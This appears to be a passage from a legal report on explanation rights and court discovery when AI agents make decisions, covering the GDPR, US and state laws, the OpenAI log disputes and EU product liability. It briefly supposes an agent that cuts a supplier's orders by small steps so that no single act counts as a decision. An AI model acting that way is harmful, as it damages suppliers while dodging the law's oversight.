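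Companies have a reasonable complaint, since some people send requests mainly to be paid to drop them. BDA's *Position paper on the proposed amendments to the GDPR* (2026), from a German employers' federation, asks for clearer examples of requests that companies may refuse. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025), a website about constitutional law, argues against the Commission's proposal because a company can't know anyone's true motive, and people could claim to be protecting their data.

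The right of access is especially valuable in countries where courts don't offer discovery. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung describes an Italian platform worker who used the right to get information, later used that information as evidence in court, and won recognition as an employee. The Commission's rule against using the right for other purposes could discourage requests like his. Letting companies refuse requests that amount to specific kinds of extortion would be better than making them guess why someone is asking.

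### American notices

In the United States, people who apply for credit have the oldest and clearest right to reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from this duty. The act has no exception for trade secrets, but official commentary on its rules lets a lender name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

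Unlike the GDPR, the act protects companies as well as individuals. If a flour mill's agent refused to sell to the American bakery on credit, the bakery could ask for written reasons within 60 days. It has no such right when the café chain's agent ends a contract, though the loss may be much larger.

California's rules on automated decision-making technology will let residents ask a business, from January 2027, how such technology made a significant decision about them, for example about a job, independent contract work, a loan, housing or healthcare. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. The business must explain the system's logic and how it used the output. Unlike a company in the EU, it may leave out trade secrets without first showing them to an authority.

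Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, but it never took effect in that form. If AI contributed to an adverse decision about someone's job, loan or home, the company would have had to give the main reasons, let the person correct wrong data and usually offer an appeal to a human. It could have withheld trade secrets, but only if it told the person that it was withholding something and on what basis, so the person would at least have known that the explanation was incomplete. After business groups complained about the cost, lawmakers postponed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that starts in January 2027.

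### Where the rights stop for agents

The original bakery, which is a company, falls outside all of these rights.

| Right | Who can use it | Treatment of trade secrets | Why it doesn't help the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of personal data (GDPR Article 15) | Individuals | Authority or court can weigh the claim | The note is about a company |
| Explanation of an automated decision (GDPR Articles 15(1)(h) and 22) | Individuals who are the subject of the decision | Authority or court must see the material and weigh the claim | The bakery isn't an individual |
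| Explanation under AI Act Article 86 | People affected by a decision involving a high-risk system | No exception of its own; other laws may restrict the right | Choosing a bread supplier isn't a high-risk use |
| Reasons for refusing credit (US) | Applicants, including companies | No exception, but brief reasons are enough | The bakery didn't apply for credit |
| California's rules | Residents | Business may withhold them | The bakery isn't an individual |
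| Colorado's 2024 law, since replaced | Residents | Company could withhold them if it told the person why | The bakery isn't an individual |

The Vienna baker is in a better position, because a note about her business is also about her. The Court of Justice has interpreted personal data to include an examiner's comments on someone's exam answers. A remark that she is late should therefore count too, and she could see it and have it corrected. Even when the supplier is a company, a memory entry such as "owner always complains" is probably the owner's personal data. The owner could ask for that entry, but not for the one about late deliveries.

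Parts of the raw chain of thought may also be the Vienna baker's personal data, but the café chain can't read them. The GDPR requires a company that handles data on another's behalf, as the developer often will, to help it answer people's requests for their data. It is unclear whether this obliges the developer to decrypt its model's reasoning. The café chain normally has a month to reply, or up to three months if the request is complex, so a developer that deletes its records after 30 days could lose the reasoning before the café chain asks for it.

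An agent can also ruin a supplier without making any single decision that looks serious. Suppose it never cancels the baker's contract but orders 5% less bread each week. After 20 weeks the chain is buying about 36% of what it used to (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The chain could argue that each order was routine and that none significantly affected her. She could reply that the Court of Justice read "decision" broadly in SCHUFA, and that the Amsterdam court treated the automatic allocation of rides as a decision because of its effect on drivers' incomes. Her argument seems better, since otherwise an agent could avoid the law by acting gradually. But she would first have to notice the pattern, and she might instead blame the weather or a new competitor.

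People the agent never assessed are in the weakest position. If the bakery loses the contract and lays off its delivery driver, the driver can't use any of these rights against the café chain, because the agent held no data about the driver and made no decision about their job. Hugging Face couldn't have used these rights against OpenAI either, because it is a company and the agents weren't assessing it.

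Companies have more rights when they depend on an online platform. Since 2020, EU law has required platforms that connect businesses with consumers to give a business specific reasons if they suspend or remove it, and usually 30 days' notice before ending the service. A bakery that sold bread through a delivery app could use this law if the app's agent dropped it. But the Digital Omnibus would repeal at least part of the law on the grounds that newer rules have made it obsolete, according to the Council of the EU. Lawmakers could instead extend it to large customers that drop small suppliers. The café chain would then have had to tell the bakery in June which deliveries were late, and would have found that none were.

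## What courts have made companies hand over

The bakery has no right to an explanation, but it can sue. An American court can then order the other side to produce almost any relevant record, including code and internal emails. It doesn't matter that the bakery is a company, or that buying bread isn't a high-risk use of AI. The hard part is getting far enough in the lawsuit to ask for the order.

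### From a complaint to the evidence

In a federal court, a lawsuit over the June cancellation would go roughly like this.

1. The bakery files a complaint setting out what happened and why it was unlawful. The defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the case. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and considers whether they add up to a plausible claim. Many judges pause discovery until they have decided.
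2. If the claim survives, the bakery requests records. The defendant usually has 30 days to produce them or object, perhaps because the request is too broad or the records are privileged.
3. The lawyers try to reach a compromise. If they fail, the bakery can file a motion to compel, which asks the judge to overrule the objections. The judge weighs how useful the records would be against the cost and intrusion of producing them.
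4. A protective order usually covers the confidential records.
5. If either side files the records with the court, the judge decides separately whether to seal them, which keeps them out of the public file.

The bakery could probably get past the first step against the café chain, because it has the contract, the email and the delivery receipts. That would be harder against the developer, because the bakery would have to make a plausible claim that the developer was careless. The evidence for that is in the developer's files, which the bakery can't request until its claim gets past the first step.

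Money doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2025) records that xAI's trade-secret suit failed because, even on its second attempt, xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from xAI's former employees. The proof might have been in OpenAI's files, or there might have been nothing to find. Courts require a plausible claim before opening a defendant's files because of that second possibility, since otherwise anyone could get into a competitor's files by suing.

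Judges sometimes relax the rule slightly by letting people allege things they only believe to be true, provided the facts are in the defendant's hands and there is some basis for the belief. Texas also lets a judge authorise questioning under oath before a lawsuit, to investigate a possible claim. But most people have to base their first complaint on what they can see from outside the company.

### What applicants and patients could see

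Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software. All of them rejected him. He couldn't see how the software had assessed him, but one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, in California, treated the timing as a sign that software had made the decision. She dismissed his claim that Workday discriminated on purpose, but let him pursue the claim that its software put certain groups at a disadvantage.

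In May 2025 Lin allowed the age-discrimination claim to go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday had told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. Mobley's lawyers wanted to include people assessed by HiredScore, a set of AI features Workday had bought from another company. Workday argued that HiredScore was a separate product, but Lin sided with Mobley in July 2025 and ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched those features on.

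Without a list of Workday's customers, many applicants can't tell whether its software ever assessed them. The list doesn't show how the software ranks people, and providing it requires no research into neural networks, so Workday's reluctance had nothing to do with the difficulty of understanding how the software works.

The families in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* also began with a pattern visible from outside the company. They sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the insurer had used a program called nH Predict to cut off payment for elderly patients' care against their doctors' advice. The program estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. According to the complaint, more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and at least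 18 reversals. The reversal rate may overstate how often the denials were wrong, because the patients who appealed may have had unusually strong cases. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

UnitedHealth says the program only guides its staff and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. He let the contract claims proceed, since the insurer had told patients in its documents that clinical staff and doctors would make these decisions. How the staff used the program therefore became central to the case. In 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce many of the internal documents the families had asked for. Neither case has reached a verdict.

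The bakery could learn from the Minnesota families. If its supply contract had promised that a manager would approve any termination, it could ask for the record of that approval without having to prove that the agent reasoned badly. The chain would have trouble arguing that the record was irrelevant or too expensive to find.

### Twenty million conversations

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to build ChatGPT, and other publishers followed. They wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeated their articles to users, which they could learn only from OpenAI's logs. Although the dispute is about copyright, it is one of the best tests so far of how much of a developer's logs a court will let outsiders see.

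The publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. They thought they would get the whole sample, but OpenAI said it had only offered to search it for relevant conversations. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations after removing details that could identify users.

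OpenAI (2025) objected that deleting names and phone numbers doesn't make a conversation meaningfully anonymous, because someone who has told ChatGPT about their finances or immigration status has still disclosed something private. It also pointed out that the court had refused to make the *Times* hand over its own staff's chats. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) also objected that nobody had asked or even notified the users. The publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2025) replied that the privacy concern was a pretext for withholding evidence.

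OpenAI also objected that most of the sample was useless to the publishers. The publishers themselves estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or between 200 and 1,200, related to their articles. OpenAI offered to find these by searching for key terms and matching strings of words, and to provide only statistics about the rest.

Wang refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she found OpenAI hadn't shown how users' privacy was at risk, given that it was removing identifying details and a protective order covered the logs. She also thought all the conversations were relevant, because those that repeated articles would support the publishers' claims and the others could support OpenAI's defence by showing what else people use ChatGPT for.

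Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders in January 2026. He wrote that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI had relied on a case about secretly recorded phone calls. Stein saw a much weaker privacy interest here because people had typed their messages into ChatGPT voluntarily, according to the National Law Review. He also found no rule requiring Wang to choose the least burdensome method.

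OpenAI's proposal was better than this outcome suggests. If its search had worked, the publishers could have counted the copied articles without reading millions of strangers' conversations. But they would have had to trust a search run by the company they were suing, which is risky. In METR's case, the transcripts OpenAI first chose left out most of the relevant activity. A neutral expert could have protected both the users and the publishers by running the search and checking a random sample of the conversations it left out.

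The bakery's request would be much easier to grant, because the records of one run contain few details about anyone else.

Courts have ordered OpenAI to produce several other kinds of record:

- A dataset used to train GPT-4. Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* reports that in January 2025 a California judge ordered OpenAI to give it to lawyers for a group of authors, rejecting the argument that this posed too many security problems.
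- In-house lawyers' messages about deleted training datasets. Wang rejected OpenAI's claim of privilege in November 2025, according to Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*, and OpenAI contested the order.
- Another 88 million ChatGPT logs, from before OpenAI began filtering out copied text, and parts of a journal kept by its president, Greg Brockman. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered both in March 2026.

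So far, the dispute over ChatGPT logs has been about users' prompts and the answers they received. It hasn't tested whether a court would order a developer to produce raw chains of thought. In a related lawsuit by the publisher Ziff Davis, *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025) put the claims about several newer models on hold, including o1, the first model whose reasoning OpenAI hid.

### Nineteen billion redactions

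An order to produce records doesn't guarantee that anyone can use them. OpenAI delivered the 20 million conversations on 15 December 2025, about two months before the end of discovery. The AI tool it used to black out names and other details had made more than 19 billion redactions, which Wang roughly estimated at over a thousand per conversation. She called it "mind boggling" and said the data were "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in late January.

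In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct throughout the case. They make two main allegations in their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

The publishers' first accusation is that OpenAI misled the court about what it could search. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI said it had no efficient way to search its training data and would need a new system to search its logs. Because of this, the publishers' experts spent days examining training data on OpenAI's laptops in a room in San Francisco. The publishers say that OpenAI had already searched for their articles by then, and that it had a collection of 78 million conversations with users' identities removed. They say they learned this only in April 2026, when they questioned OpenAI's witness for a second time.

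Wang had ordered the second session. She found that the witness "was not sufficiently or properly prepared" for the first, and that repeated objections had frustrated the questioning (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes*, 2026). Her findings carry more weight than the publishers' allegations because they come from the judge.

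The publishers' second allegation is that OpenAI destroyed billions of conversations after the *Times* sued, and compressed tens of billions more into a form it couldn't search. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, but she refused within days (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). The publishers say deletions continued anyway, and that more than a million of the 20 million conversations they had chosen were gone when OpenAI came to produce them. OpenAI replaced the missing conversations with others.

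OpenAI denies wrongdoing. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) quotes the company calling the motion an "end run around proving their case". OpenAI said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American history. It also argued that the publishers were objecting to routine practices in a hard-fought case, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026). *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the allegations "blatantly false". Earlier in the case, OpenAI had said that the 78 million conversations were copies from the same pool of data as the sample and so offered the publishers nothing new.

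Some of the conversations were deleted because users had asked OpenAI to delete them or had started them in a temporary mode. Keeping them meant breaking a promise to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. That was a good reason to ask the judge to change her order, but OpenAI still had to follow it while it applied.

The publishers have asked the court for a severe punishment, a finding that the logs show "substantial and systematic" copying, or would have shown it if OpenAI had produced them properly. OpenAI would be barred from arguing otherwise. This would take away any advantage OpenAI gained from missing logs. But complete logs might have shown only a little copying, so the publishers could win a finding they could not have proved. They have also asked the court to make OpenAI pay their costs and to forbid it to rely on the flawed sample, and these penalties would be easier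 to justify.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported in November that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein* quotes a schedule that gave the two sides until 18 December to exchange arguments about ChatGPT's answers, if the publishers chose to pursue that part of the case. The lawsuit will be almost three years old by then. According to O'Brien and Noveck, the *Times* has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies, including another against Perplexity, whereas the bakery was considering whether to spend $38,000.

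### Evidence for the parties and evidence for the public

The public can't look up the 20 million conversations in the court's files. Companies usually give discovery material directly to the other side, and a protective order stops the recipients from passing it on. The public can claim a right to see a record mainly when someone files it to influence a judge's decision. Whoever wants to keep the record secret then has to justify doing so.

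Trade-secret arguments that win a protective order can still fail when a company asks to seal court filings. In July 2025, Judge Wang refused to seal parts of filings that OpenAI said contained proprietary information about its technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Shield 'Sensitive' Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), from a case against Anthropic, likewise begins with the public's right to know what its courts are doing.

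The same California court made another order on 3 December 2026, in litigation over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. An 18-year-old killed eight people there in February, six of them children. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the shooter's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and the shooter had opened another. The claimants already had the chat logs, and OpenAI wanted the court to keep them sealed.

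Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley mostly refused. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) sets out her answers to OpenAI's arguments:

- OpenAI pointed to the police investigation, but the police hadn't asked for secrecy.
- It mentioned British Columbia's privacy law. Corley found the reference vague. No person or body in the province had claimed a privacy interest in more than a month, and the provincial government opposed sealing.
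- It relied on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts companies from disclosing their users' electronic communications. Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the act applied to ChatGPT.

She also thought it "particularly inappropriate" to seal everything when the press had already reported many of the conversations. She found that OpenAI hadn't shown the specific, compelling reasons required for secrecy.

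Corley ordered the release of the logs on 8 December, with narrow redactions. Conversations that gave advice about explosives or other weapons will stay out of the public file while the two sides work out a proposal for sealing them. The claimants had also wanted to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. Corley refused, because the lawsuits are partly about how ChatGPT answered someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

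The argument about the Stored Communications Act may matter most to other harmed people. Courts have generally read the act as stopping email providers and social networks from giving a user's messages to someone who is suing, unless the user agrees. If the act covered ChatGPT, OpenAI could use it to refuse requests like the one from Suzanne Adams's estate for her son's chats. Corley's decision makes that harder, but other judges can disagree with her, and OpenAI may make a better case next time.

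Secrecy in one lawsuit can also keep evidence from people in another. In Ontario, a judge agreed to seal some evidence in Canadian publishers' case against OpenAI. Canadian Lawyer reports that before the order was signed, lawyers for a claimant in British Columbia got an expert's unredacted affidavit from the public file. They later tried to use it in their own case. The Ontario Superior Court of Justice (2026) had to consider whether the sealing order covered a document the lawyers already had. If the bakery sues and gets its records under a protective order, the next supplier may have to pay to fight for the same records again.

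### Winning with a screenshot

Some harmed people can win without seeing any of the company's records. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada then refused to pay because its policy didn't allow applications after the trip. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

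In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer had a screenshot of what the airline's chatbot told him. He brought his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes online. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that a company is responsible for what is on its website, and that customers have no reason to check one part of it against another. It found that the airline had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

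Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system its chatbot was, and Moffatt didn't need any. He only had to show what the chatbot told him, that it was wrong, and that he relied on it. The bakery's contract claim against the café chain is similar, but the bakery's $40,000 loss is too large for most American small-claims courts, so it would probably need a lawyer.

Moffatt never learned why the chatbot got the policy wrong. It might have used an old version of the page or misread the current one. He had little reason to care once he had his money, but another customer might get the same wrong answer. A simple claim can therefore compensate the person harmed without making the company disclose its records.

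### Europe's new product liability rules

Most European countries have nothing like American discovery. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives some people a narrower version. The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a claimant can't enforce the directive itself against a private company.

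The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. If a defect causes damage, the manufacturer is liable even if it was careful. The developer of a faulty model may be liable too, because a model can be a component of the agent. The café chain only uses the agent, so it would generally not be liable under these rules unless it had substantially changed the product.

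Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to property or data. Property that someone uses only for work doesn't count, and neither does data they use for work.

| What an agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Turns on a family's oven at night and starts a fire that injures a child | Yes, as personal injury |
| Deletes the family's photographs | Yes, as loss of data they didn't use for work |
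| Deletes a company's customer database | No, the claimant is a company and the data were for work |
| Cancels the Vienna baker's contract | No, the loss is purely financial |
| Rejects a job applicant because of her age | No, discrimination isn't one of the listed harms |

Suppose the family with the oven sues the agent's manufacturer. Under Article 9, they must first present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. They have the remains of the oven, and perhaps a phone notification that the agent had switched it on. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It must consider trade secrets, and can limit who sees them. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which should discourage companies from overwhelming a family with 100,000 pages of logs.

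If the family still can't prove its case, Article 10 treats commercial and technical opacity differently. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective, so withholding the records raises the company's chance of losing. Even if the manufacturer discloses everything, the family's expert may be unable to explain why the agent turned on the oven. In that case, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that what it is trying to prove is likely. Under the directive's recitals, the family doesn't have to explain how the AI system works inside.

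The manufacturer can rebut either presumption, for example by showing that someone else used the phone to turn on the oven. This seems fair, because the manufacturer is best placed to find out what happened and has a strong reason to do so. Lawyers will probably argue for years about when proof becomes "excessively" difficult, and courts in different countries may set different thresholds.

The presumptions help people get compensation more than they help them find out what happened. A manufacturer that would rather pay than reveal its agent's reasoning can refuse to disclose it, accept the presumption and lose the case. Article 9 also covers only evidence the defendant has. If a separate platform holds the log, or the manufacturer deleted its copy before anyone complained, the family will have to rely on national law.

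In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have covered more people. It dealt with claims based on fault, and companies could have used it as well as individuals. Even before a lawsuit, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system if the company had refused a potential claimant's request for it. That would have helped a rejected job applicant who needed the records to find out whether they had grounds to sue. The bakery would still have had no right to records, because buying bread isn't a high-risk use. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.
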